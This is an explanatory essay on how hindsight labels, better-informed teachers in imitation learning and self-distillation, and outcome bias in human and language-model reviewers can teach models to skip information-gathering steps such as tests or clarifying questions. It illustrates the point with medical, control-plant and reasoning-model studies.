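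A related method, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step. According to lecture slides based on Sutton and Barto's textbook, it cannot produce policies that act to gain information, but it can work surprisingly well. A planner of this kind can still choose a test, as the averages in the two-cause example show, but nothing in its calculation favors the test over a delay with a smaller penalty.

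Hindsight is much safer if no action can reveal extra information. Sinclair and colleagues study cloud computing, where an operator assigns virtual machines to physical ones without knowing what customers will request next. The operator's choices affect neither what customers request nor whether the operator sees it. The researchers therefore replay past requests, compute the best assignments in hindsight, and train a model on the resulting values. In simulations with real request data from a large cloud provider, this was the only approach that consistently beat the rules in use, by 0.1% to 5%. Later steps in these calculations still rely on requests the operator could not yet have seen. The researchers call the resulting error "hindsight bias", a technical term unrelated to the psychological one, and show that it is small for many problems of this kind.

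In an example from Arora and colleagues, a drone searching for a car can climb to see the whole area or fly straight to one square of a grid. Climbing brings no reward in itself, and the drone would never do it if the car's location were already known.

### The failed link and the frozen module

Ruzbahani's study, the most detailed on the problem in training data, introduced a data set called TE-GvA. It contains 9,908 decisions from 1,990 incidents in a simulated chemical plant, with 4 to 35 possible actions for each decision. The plant is a version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a common benchmark in control engineering.

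In the central incident, the readings from one group of sensors stop changing. Either the network link has failed and the controller keeps using the last values it received, or the module that digitises the readings has frozen and keeps sending the same ones. The two faults look identical from the control room. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module about an hour. After the wrong repair, the plant continues to run on old readings and may drift into an emergency shutdown, which carries a 100-point penalty. Tracing the link takes two minutes, carries a 0.2-point penalty and identifies the fault correctly 97% of the time.

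To label a decision, the simulator saves the full state of the plant and tries every action from there. After each action, a fixed set of rules runs the response for up to three hours. The simulator repeats this four times per action, with the same random disturbances for every action, so that luck affects the comparison less. The recorded costs are hindsight labels because the true fault stays the same throughout.

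For the belief labels, Ruzbahani runs a twin of each incident with the other fault. The twin repeats everything the operator did up to the decision, and the simulator then tries the same actions there. The belief label is

belief label = P(true fault) × cost with the true fault + P(other fault) × cost with the other fault,

where the probabilities reflect what the operator has seen so far. In the set of ordinary incidents, which Ruzbahani calls the natural set, the link starts as the cause with a probability of 52%. An automatic monitor reports a failed link with a 5% chance in each 36-second window, and it almost never reports a healthy one. A single report therefore raises the probability of a failed link above 99%. Six minutes of silence lowers it to about 39%, if one ignores delays in delivery. Suppose that repairing the link costs 2 points if the link has failed and 102 if it hasn't.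 At 52%, the belief label is about 50, while the hindsight label is either 2 or 102.

If the probabilities are correct and the twin is faithful, both kinds of label have the same average, but Proposition 1 in the study shows that the hindsight labels vary more. The extra variance is at least p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of one cause and d is the difference in cost between the two.

In the two-cause example, this noise can hide the value of the test. If only five training cases look alike, there is a 17% chance that all five have cause A. Treating for A then appears to cost nothing, and the model learns to skip the test. With ten such cases, the chance is about 3%. With belief labels, every case has a cost of 30, so even one case is enough to show the test's value.

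Ruzbahani counted how often gathering evidence was the best action, both in the natural set and in a stress set, which has more incidents where the right repair depends on the evidence. The figures of 1.1% and 1.3% under hindsight labels cover all decisions. For ambiguous decisions alone, meaning those where the fault was in the link or the module, the comparison is:

| Ambiguous decisions | Gathering best, hindsight labels | Gathering best, belief labels |
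|---|---|---|
| Natural set | 1.6% | 15.5% |
| Stress set, all | about 1.8% | 23.0% |
| Stress set, with a backup channel | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Stress set, without a backup channel | 1.8% | 33.1% |

The gap remains large when both columns cover the same decisions. It is widest where the operator has no backup channel for the readings, because an operator with a backup can easily switch to it, which helps with either fault.

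Nearly all the value of gathering information came from tracing the link. Asking a human operator for a diagnosis was never the best action under either kind of label, although the operator names the right fault 85% of the time. The rules for the simulated response ignore the operator's report, so asking adds a 4-point penalty without changing what happens next. This is the same mistake as the doctor ignoring the test result, and belief labels do not correct it.

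### What the labels did to trained models

Ruzbahani then trained the same kind of model, a combination of many small decision trees, once on each kind of label, and measured regret on incidents held back from training. Regret is how much worse the model's chosen action was than the best one available. In the stress set, belief labels reduced average regret by 11%, from 2.20 to 1.95 points (95% interval for the reduction: 0.04 to 0.51 points). For ambiguous decisions without a backup channel, regret fell by 27%. With a backup channel, the two models did about equally well, perhaps because the simulated response switches to the backup after a wrong first step, which limits the damage.

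In the natural set, the reduction was only 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). The choice of action affected the probability of a shutdown in only 116 of the set's 784 decisions, so the evaluation was unlikely to detect a small benefit. Belief labels may matter little in ordinary incidents, or the set may be too small to show their effect.

These scores also used belief labels as the standard, which could favour the model trained on those labels. Ruzbahani therefore scored both models again using hindsight costs, which do not depend on estimated probabilities. The reduction for ambiguous decisions without a backup was then 21% and still statistically significant. For the whole stress set, it was 9%, with an interval that just included zero.

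Both models learned to predict costs, so the experiment compares noisier labels with cleaner ones. It does not show what happens to a model trained to name the best action in hindsight, which in theory is much worse. The closest result comes from labels that treat the most likely fault, given the evidence, as certain. An engineer would produce such labels by diagnosing each case before labelling it. In the two-cause example, the engineer would diagnose A every time and record a cost of zero for treating A. Compared with hindsight labels, these labels increased regret by 0.59 points in the stress set and 0.38 in the natural set, though neither increase was significant when scored by hindsight costs.

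All the trained models gathered evidence more often than the belief labels indicated. In 75 stress-set decisions, acting directly was at least 10 points better, but the tree-based model trained on belief labels still gathered evidence in 47% of them, and a neural network did so in 88%. A model that cannot predict the right repair may instead choose an observation that uses few resources, so poor predictions can lead to too many tests as well as too few.

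Accuracy was misleading here too. Acting was better than gathering information in 86% of decisions in the stress set, so always acting was more accurate than any trained model. But a fixed policy that acts first had a regret of 6.35 points, more than three times the best model's.

All these figures come from one simulated plant, and Ruzbahani chose its costs and timings. The share of ambiguous decisions where gathering information is best hardly changed when the cost of a shutdown ranged from 25 to 400 points. A more serious limit is that the probabilities in the belief labels are correct by construction, because they use the same rules that generate the evidence. They also assume that the time of the fault is known. A hospital or a real plant would have to estimate the probabilities, though moderate errors did little harm in the simulation. Halving or doubling the weight of the evidence,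 or shifting the starting odds by a factor of 2.7, never made the model significantly worse across all decisions than hindsight labels did. The belief labels also cover only the confusion between link and module, and the data set still uses hindsight labels for every other uncertainty.

Neither Ruzbahani nor Ginsberg documents a deployed advisory system that cut back on tests because of hindsight labels. The nearest real example is the bridge program, which lost tricks at cards because of its blind spot.

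### Later outcomes as a score for forecasts

Later outcomes are still a sound basis for scoring forecasts. When training a forecasting model, Turtel and colleagues keep later facts out of the inputs by dropping any article with a missing or unclear date. A second model, which is not updated during training, uses later articles to determine only whether the event happened, without access to the forecast.

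The researchers, at Lightning Rod Labs, built 5,620 questions this way and trained the model on 5,120 of them. The training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025, and all the evaluation forecasts from February 2025 or later. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score fell 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. The trained model's calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

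This model forecasts events and does not choose tests. But someone who has a good probability for each cause and knows the costs can use the formula for the value of information to work out whether a test is worthwhile. Errors in the probability matter most near the threshold. Suppose a model assigns A a probability of 97%, but A is the cause in only 88% of cases like this one. That gap is slightly smaller than the average gap on the Metaculus questions after training. Someone who relies on the 97% will skip the perfect test and lose 12 on average instead of 5.

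## What does a model learn from a teacher who knew more?

A developer can avoid setting a penalty for every action by training a model to copy someone who already does the task well. This method, imitation learning, uses examples that pair a situation with what a teacher, either a person or a program, did in it. Developers often give a teacher program privileged information, which is information the model won't have when it is used, because a well-informed teacher is easier to build and makes fewer mistakes. For example, to teach a robot to cross a building, they can let the teacher read the shortest route off a complete map, while the robot has only a camera.

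A teacher with a map never has to look around, so the robot gets no examples of doing so. The imitation gap is the loss in performance that results when a model copies a teacher who could see more than it can. The chest-pain training row creates the same gap, with the doctor at noon as the teacher.

### The lighthouse

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the gap with a simple game. A student starts at square 0 on a line of squares numbered from −N to N. The goal is equally likely to be at either end, and the student should reach it in as few steps as possible. The teacher knows which end it is and walks straight there in N steps. The student can see only i squares in each direction but remembers everything it has seen.

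Until an end comes into view, the student's observations are the same whether the goal is on the left or the right. The teacher's advice is "left" in half of these situations and "right" in the other half. A student that copies this advice as closely as it can therefore steps left or right with equal probability. Once it happens to come within sight of an end, its observations show where the goal is, and it walks there.

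A student that searched systematically would pick a direction, keep walking, and turn back if the goal wasn't there. Some arithmetic shows how much better this is. Either way, the student must first cover the N − i squares that separate it from a view of an end. The search takes N − i steps to do so, and a random walk takes (N − i)² on average. After that, the goal is either i steps ahead or 2N − i steps behind, which averages N. The expected totals are

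systematic search: (N − i) + N

random steps: (N − i)² + N.

For a student that sees one square in each direction, this gives:

| Distance to each end (N) | Teacher | Systematic search | Copying the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 91 |
| 50 | 50 | 99 | 2,451 |

The teacher knows where the goal is, so it never demonstrates a search. Searching means walking towards an end that may be the wrong one, and turning round if it is. More demonstrations from this teacher would not help the model learn to search, because none of them would show this behaviour.

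This version of the game assumes that the teacher also gives advice in situations it would never reach on its own. If the student learned only from recordings of the teacher's own walks, it would make a different mistake. Every recording that starts with a step to the right continues to the right, so the student would pick a direction at random and stick to it. Half the time it would arrive at the wrong end, where no recording shows what to do next.

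Weihs and colleagues also trained students in a two-dimensional version. Students that copied a teacher with the same range of sight did nearly as well as possible. When the teacher could see even slightly farther, the student's performance dropped sharply, though the largest differences in sight did not always give the worst results.

### Averaging over what the student cannot see

The random steps follow from a general result, which Weihs and colleagues prove for a student that learns to match the teacher's probabilities:

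π_student(o) = E[ π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o ]

Here S is the full situation, f(S) is the part of it that the student can see, and π stands for the probabilities of the possible actions. When the student sees o, it acts according to the teacher's average behaviour over all situations that look like o. This is because the student must assign the same probabilities in all these situations, so its total cross-entropy (the usual training penalty) depends only on the teacher's average and is lowest when the student matches it.

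Suppose a teacher already knows the chest-pain patients' scan results. It gives a blood thinner to the 24% with a clot, withholds it from the rest, and never orders a scan. A student that sees only what is known when patients arrive learns to treat 24% of them at random and to scan nobody. Training on labels for the best action in hindsight has the same effect.

A real doctor orders the scan, and a developer can keep this step in the data. If the 9:00 label is "order a scan", the noon label is "blood thinner", and the noon inputs include the scan result, the model has an example of gathering information. It still lacks anything the doctor saw at the bedside that nobody recorded.

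A student that copies a better-informed teacher can lose a lot by skipping one small step. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 points and the other a tiger that carries a 100-point penalty. Listening at the doors carries a 1-point penalty and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. A teacher who already knows opens the right door without listening. A student that copies this teacher doesn't listen either, so it opens a door at random and averages −45 points. A student that listens first gets 9, ignoring a small discount for delay.

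### Repairs in games and robotics

Developers often begin with imitation and then switch to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and learns from a reward. Weihs and colleagues give an example where this works worse than reinforcement learning alone. There are four doors. One needs a long code, and opening it earns 1 point. The other three need no code. One of them, chosen at random, earns 2 points, and each of the other two loses 2. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it. A student that copies the teacher doesn't know, so it opens one of the three at random and averages −0.67 points, although it could always get 1 by learning the code. If it then switches to reinforcement learning, it has to unlearn its habit of opening the easy doors and then find the code by chance.

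Their own method decides in each situation how much to rely on the teacher. It minimises

w × (imitation penalty) + (1 − w) × (reward penalty), with w = e^(−αd).

The developers find d by training an auxiliary student only to imitate the teacher, then measuring how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. The constant α sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The main student copies the teacher when d is small, because the auxiliary student can predict the teacher's actions, and learns from reward when the teacher acts on hidden facts and d is large. In the four-door game, this method reached the best possible average of 1, compared with −0.59 for imitation alone and −0.17 for other combinations of imitation and reward.

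The results were less uniform in simulated homes. When the task was to reach a given point, the method succeeded in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 76.7% for imitation alone and 79.0% for reward alone. When the task was to find a named object, reward alone did slightly better than the method (31.6% compared with 29.9%). The method also depends on the student being able to try bad actions safely, which is possible in a simulator but not in an emergency department.

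Vuorio and colleagues' method needs no reward signal. It first infers from the demonstrations what the teacher wants, such as gold. It then works out how an agent without the teacher's knowledge should pursue that goal, and this may include listening. But if the demonstrations include no listening, they can't show how large the penalty for listening is, so the developer has to supply a plausible range. The developer therefore has to think of the missing step in advance. For a fruit-picking robot that learns from people, the developer might need to notice that people judge ripeness partly by touch, and that a robot without touch should turn a doubtful fruit round to look at the other side.

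A more direct fix is to stop the teacher from using facts that the student lacks. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, train two encoders, networks that turn the teacher's and student's views of the same moment into lists of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar, which tends to keep the information present in both views and discard the rest. The teacher then learns from reward using only these numbers, so it has to learn behavior that the student can imitate.

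One of their tasks closely resembles the lighthouse. An agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 60 steps to reach a target corner. Only the teacher's original view shows which of the four corners is the target. Students that copied an ordinary teacher succeeded 24% of the time. Asking that teacher for more advice in the situations the students reached raised this only to 38%. With the restricted teacher, the students always succeeded. To check that the restriction worked, the researchers trained another network to guess the target corner from the teacher's numbers. It was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as chance.

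In another task, the student can see only the three squares in front of it and has to turn to look for obstacles, while an ordinary teacher sees in every direction and doesn't need to turn. The student succeeded 12% of the time when it copied the ordinary teacher and every time when it copied the restricted one.

Students that learned from reward alone, without a teacher, also succeeded every time in these two tasks. The restricted teacher helped more in a three-dimensional task with camera images, where its students succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 78% for students trained on reward alone. When Mammadov and colleagues let the students see everything an ordinary teacher could see, students trained with the other imitation methods also came close to their teachers, which supports the view that missing information caused the failures. The restricted-teacher method needs paired views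 of the same moments, and the researchers do not prove that it always removes all the information the student lacks.

### Language models that see the worked solution

In 2026 many researchers used a similar arrangement to train language models to reason. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also receives privileged information, usually a worked solution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review this work. The student first writes its own answer to a problem. The teacher then goes through that answer and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which at one position is

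D = Σ_v p_T(v) log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) ),

where p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p_S(v) is the student's.

The student gets feedback on every token without needing a larger model as its teacher. The original version used one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem. It was compared with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that rewards only correct final answers. GRPO typically used eight answers per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long.

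The averaging result applies here too. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves that the student best matches the teacher by learning the teacher's average over all cases with the same text so far. It also gives an example in which the teacher always succeeds but the student learns nothing, because the teacher's hints cancel out on average. In that example, the student's chance of success on an answer of T tokens stays at 2^(1−T), or about 0.2% for ten tokens.

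In mathematics, a student can in principle work out the solution because it follows from the problem, whereas in the lighthouse case no amount of thinking reveals which end of the line has the goal. The mathematics student mainly needs to learn to do the work that the teacher could skip.

### The study of lost doubt

In March 2026, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, examined what happens to a model's expressions of doubt. They took 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved only some of the time, and gave the model different amounts of help. They then counted ten words that often signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check":

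| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The rate of doubt words fell by about two thirds, from 14 to 5 per thousand tokens, so shorter answers alone don't explain why there were fewer of them. A model that can read the solution rarely needs to write "wait" and try another approach.

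The researchers next trained the model on either 800 correct answers it had written without help or 800 it had written while seeing the solution. Training on the unaided answers changed accuracy little, from 54.8% to 51.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Training on the aided answers cut it to 20.2%, and cut accuracy on a broader set of 500 problems from 92.2% to 65.5%. All the training answers were correct, so a developer who checked only their conclusions would have found nothing wrong. But the aided answers were also about six times shorter, so this experiment alone cannot show whether accuracy fell because they expressed less doubt or because they contained less reasoning in general.

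Self-distillation itself had a similar effect. With the full solution as privileged information, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. To test whether the missing doubt words mattered, Kim and colleagues reran GRPO with a penalty on those words. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with self-distillation. This is the study's best evidence that suppressing doubt does harm, but the shorter reasoning could also explain the drop.

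The same researchers also explain why others had reported gains from self-distillation. On a chemistry data set with only six types of question, it improved accuracy faster than GRPO and shortened the answers. When trained on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, the model quickly reached high scores on those problems, with answers up to eight times shorter, but its accuracy on unfamiliar competition problems fell. A student that keeps seeing the same few kinds of problem may not need to hesitate, just as a student in the lighthouse game would not need to search if the goal were always on the right.

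### Gains, losses and the missing comparison

Other researchers have found clear gains in mathematics. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and averaged its accuracy over three competitions. Standard self-distillation raised it from 38.6% to 42.8%, and GRPO to 40.5%. Their version, which also shows the teacher the student's complete attempt and trains the teacher to stay close to the student, raised it to 48.4%. The extra privileged information was useful here, but the teacher also had to adapt to what the student could learn.

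In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation helped only under narrow conditions. In one comparison, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B in mathematics from 34.0% to 38.0%, slightly more than GRPO did, and used 0.66 hours of processor time compared with 114 for GRPO. But it lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version from 64.1% to 60.8%, while GRPO left that accuracy nearly unchanged at 63.4%. Self-distillation may well be worth trying when the model is small and little processor time is available.

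A student's improvement over the starting model may not come from the worked solution its teacher saw. To check this, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, also trained students with a teacher that saw only the problem. The teacher used the model's "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before answering, while the student practised with that mode off. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points with no reference, by 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, and by 3.1 with a polished solution. The solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for comparing six kinds of reference. In another small model, a full reasoning trace added 2 points at one stage of training.

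In October, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) reached a stronger conclusion in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. In evaluations without thinking mode, students whose teacher had seen only the problem beat those whose teacher had seen the solution, by 15.2 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Most of the benefit came from a teacher in thinking mode guiding a student that answered directly. When both used the same mode, standard self-distillation gave no lasting gain.

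With the solution, the teachers solved between 41% and 64% of a set of hard problems, compared with at most 3% without it. But when Qiu and Agarwal showed them partial answers that already contained a mistake, they recognised the mistake in only 13% to 26% of cases, so knowing the solution was evidently not enough for them to see where an attempt had gone wrong.

These studies also complicate the explanation based on doubt. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, privileged teachers made words such as "wait" and "check" less likely both in the set-up where students improved and in one where they got worse, which used long practice answers in thinking mode. Weakening the training pressure against those words barely changed how often the students used them. The penalty experiment suggests that suppressing doubt can lower accuracy, but such suppression does not predict which training runs will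 fail.

What the teacher sees also matters, though researchers disagree about how. Robert and Qader propose that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it in use. A self-driving car can learn from a teacher that knows the exact positions of other cars, because its camera shows them too. A program's error message also meets this condition, since the student can run the program again. In one coding comparison they cite, teachers that saw such messages raised accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Under this rule, a bare final answer should be the least useful, and it was in experiments by Li and colleagues. Averaged over five models with short practice answers, accuracy rose by 0.9 points when the teacher saw a full solution and fell by 3.7 when it saw only the answer. But accuracy fell by just 0.7 when the teacher saw the solution to an unrelated problem,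 which the rule does not explain.

By this rule, a scan result is safe to use as privileged information only if the student can order the scan and learns to do so. None of these experiments let the student choose to seek information, since they used mathematics and code tasks where it had nobody to ask. They also used models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

### Why a guess can beat a question

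Chat assistants can learn to skip a useful question even when nobody gives them a worked solution. Developers commonly train them on preference labels from annotators, who read a conversation, compare possible next replies and say which is better. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this practice teaches models to guess. An annotator who sees only the next reply compares a complete answer with a question the user has not yet answered.

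The annotator also knows how they understood the request, while the model doesn't. Suppose that 60% of people who ask about "football" mean soccer and 40% mean American football. To an annotator who has soccer in mind, a direct answer about soccer seems complete, and a clarifying question seems unnecessary. If most annotators think this way, the guess gets better ratings than the question. But it satisfies only 60% of users, while a question followed by the right answer could satisfy all of them. This is the same mistake as picking the best action for each case before averaging.

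The proposed remedy is to score a clarifying question only after the conversation has continued to a final answer. For each possible meaning of the request, a simulated user replies to the question, and the model then answers. The question's score is the share of simulated users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way and is preferred in a tie, so that the model does not ask needlessly.

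The researchers trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to ask such questions, and evaluated them on 1,960 factual queries, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. They measured F1, which rewards a set of answers for including the expected ones and leaving out others:

| Model | Direct answer | Asks, trained on ratings of single replies | Asks, trained on later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
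| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring replies by later turns improved all three models' questions. But the ratings of single replies came from a general-purpose scoring model, while the later-turn scores used the expected answers for the same kind of factual query, so some of the improvement may come from more closely matched training data.

Teaching a model when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could ask or answer asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, far below the version that always asked. Its choices matched human judgments of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely more often than random choices did (52.1%). It was somewhat better at recognising when it could safely answer directly (61.9% against 55.4%). The method also stops after one clarifying question, so it cannot teach a model to ask another if the first reply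 leaves doubt.

Clarifying questions raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous queries. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that such questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated users had access to the expected answer when they wrote their replies. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but that filter would not catch replies that only hinted at it. A real person asking who won a football match knows which kind of football they mean but not who won, and a simulated user should know no more than that.

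## How does knowing the outcome bias the people who label decisions?

Many training labels come from people who read a finished case and judge a decision made earlier in it. A hospital might ask a panel of senior doctors to read the chest-pain patient's complete chart and mark the 9:00 decision to scan as justified or unnecessary. The panel members know what the scan found, which can distort their judgment in two ways.

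Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable than it was, while outcome bias makes a decision look better or worse because of how it turned out. Suppose a doctor sends home a patient who has a 2% chance of a clot, and the patient turns out to have one. A reviewer with hindsight bias might say the chance was closer to 20%. A reviewer with outcome bias might accept the 2% and still call the discharge a mistake because the patient came to harm. Giving reviewers the correct odds can therefore reduce hindsight bias without reducing outcome bias.

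*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes three forms of the bias. People may misremember their own forecast, believe that the event was likely all along, or overrate their own ability to have predicted it. Panel members who never made a forecast can't misremember one, but they can still make the other two mistakes.

### The founding experiments

Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known early experiments, in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). Participants read a short account of the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four endings had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account.

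People who had heard no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had heard that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% and 38%. Participants also judged different facts in the account to be relevant depending on the ending they had heard. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and their estimates still shifted toward it.

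Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, repeated this kind of experiment with 90 students. In one scenario, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical and the storm either strengthens or weakens. Students who did not know what happened gave the actual outcome a 49.8% chance, and students who knew gave it 58.9%. The experimenters had explained the bias to everyone beforehand and asked them to ignore the outcome.

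In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had students rate decisions, including a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would raise the man's life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On these figures, the operation gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, compared with 10 without it. Whether he recovers or dies doesn't change that calculation. But students rated the decision as better when he recovered, although they understood that they had all the information the doctor had. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

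Baron and Hershey found the same pattern with gambles for money. Students even judged a choice to be better when the option the gambler had turned down did badly. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists later studies that found outcome bias in judgments of business decisions and ratings of football players.

Knowing the outcome also biases medical experts. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that described the same care but changed the injury from temporary to permanent, or the reverse. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury became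 temporary. The change significantly affected judgments in 15 of the 21 cases.

Every reviewer in that study knew that the patient had been harmed, so the 31 points reflect only how bad the harm was. Reviewers may be more lenient still when the patient went home well. A model trained on such ratings as labels for good and bad care would partly learn to predict the severity of injuries.

### From a reviewer's mark to a training label

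Suppose the panel reviews 100 patients with chest pain who all had a scan, and 24 of them had a clot. The developer pairs each patient's 9:00 facts with the panel's label. If the panel labels every scan without a clot "unnecessary", the label repeats the scan result. For patients who look alike on arrival, 76% of the labels are "unnecessary", so a model that gives the most common label advises against all the scans, including the 24 that showed a clot.

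A less extreme bias is enough to make "unnecessary" the most common label, if the panel applies it to at least about two thirds of the scans without a clot.

A rule can build in the same mistake even when no one reviews the individual cases. American policymakers and insurers have used discharge diagnoses to decide which emergency department visits were unnecessary. Under such a rule, a patient who arrives with chest pain and is diagnosed with acid reflux counts as someone who should have seen a family doctor. But the patient did not know the diagnosis beforehand, and the visit was how they found out.

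In *Comparison of Presenting Complaint vs Discharge Diagnosis for Identifying "Nonemergency" Emergency Department Visits* (JAMA, 2013), Maria Raven and colleagues measured how poorly discharge diagnoses identify nonemergency visits. They applied a modified version of a common algorithm to 34,942 visits from a national survey and found that 6.3% had a discharge diagnosis that a primary-care doctor could have treated. But the complaints those patients had arrived with accounted for 88.7% of all visits.

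Triage staff judged that 11.1% of the visits with those complaints needed immediate or emergency care, and 12.5% of the visits ended in admission to hospital. Of the admitted patients, 3.4% went straight to an operating room. Only about 7% of the visits with these complaints (6.3 ÷ 88.7) ended with a diagnosis suitable for primary care, so telling all these patients to stay away would be wrong far more often than right.

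A model would usually have more information than the complaint, such as age and pulse, and might identify some low-risk patients. It could properly predict a minor diagnosis, but the developer shouldn't treat that diagnosis as proof that the patient should not have come.

### Why the bias can run either way

Knowing the outcome can make labelers too critical of a doctor's decision to order or skip a test. A scan that comes back normal looks like wasted money, and skipping the scan looks negligent if the patient turns out to have a clot.

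In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), researchers gave groups of British doctors the same psychiatric case and revealed one of three endings halfway through the discussion. When nothing bad had happened, the doctors thought far better of the original plan than they had before. Doctors who learned that the patient had killed someone pointed to warnings about danger to others that they had given less attention earlier. Those who learned of a suicide said they had been too sensitive to the risk to others. The endings changed how the doctors judged the case and how sure they felt, but not which plan they preferred. These preliminary results come from ten doctors, so they describe how the bias can work but not how common it is.

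Whether a model learns to order too many tests or too few can therefore depend on which cases a hospital sends for review. Imagine two groups of 1,000 patients who look alike on arrival and have a 2% chance of a clot. The doctors send the first group home and scan the second:

| Cases that the panel reviews | Number | Likely mark | Advice the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients sent home who returned with a clot | 20 | "Should have scanned" | Scan every patient like this |
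| Scanned patients without a clot | 980 | "Unnecessary scan" | Scan no patient like this |

A department that investigates complaints would produce the first row, and one that wants to cut spending would produce the second. A doctor can't learn from either set of labels whether a 2% risk justifies a scan, because that depends on the harm from a missed clot and the cost and risks of scanning.

In *Complexity in simulation-based education*, Motavalli and Nestel (2016) describe a medical student treating a simulated patient whose blood pressure drops, improves briefly and then collapses. Afterwards the student and the instructor agree that he should have called for help much earlier, and other students resolve to do so. But sending the only nurse for help would have taken her away from a patient who might have recovered with treatment. Motavalli and Nestel suspect that students who then call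 for help at the slightest sign of trouble have learned to manage a simulation rather than a patient. Developers would risk the same result if they trained a model only on reviews of simulations that end in cardiac arrest.

### Do language models share the bias?

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human reviewers because the models can grade thousands of decisions cheaply. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known weaknesses of this approach. A model with this weakness ignores errors in the reasoning and grades only whether the final result is right. A lucky guess could then earn a better grade than a careful decision that went wrong.

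Older models had a strong hindsight bias. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave four models an experiment that Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń had designed for people. Each participant estimated the probability of an accident, learned whether it had happened, and then judged the probability again, along with the negligence and blame of the person involved. People's judgments differed by at most 0.83 standard deviations depending on whether the accident had happened. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the differences ranged from 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations.

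These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger number. If people's answers had varied as little as the models' did, the human figure would be about 1.5. Most of the models' reactions were probably still larger than people's.

According to Nakayashiki's summary in *Lessons from Luck* (2026), Misaki Matsuura and colleagues found in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (2026) that language models' judgments shift when the models see a patient's complete timeline. A model grading a 9:00 decision is in this position if it can also see the noon treatment.

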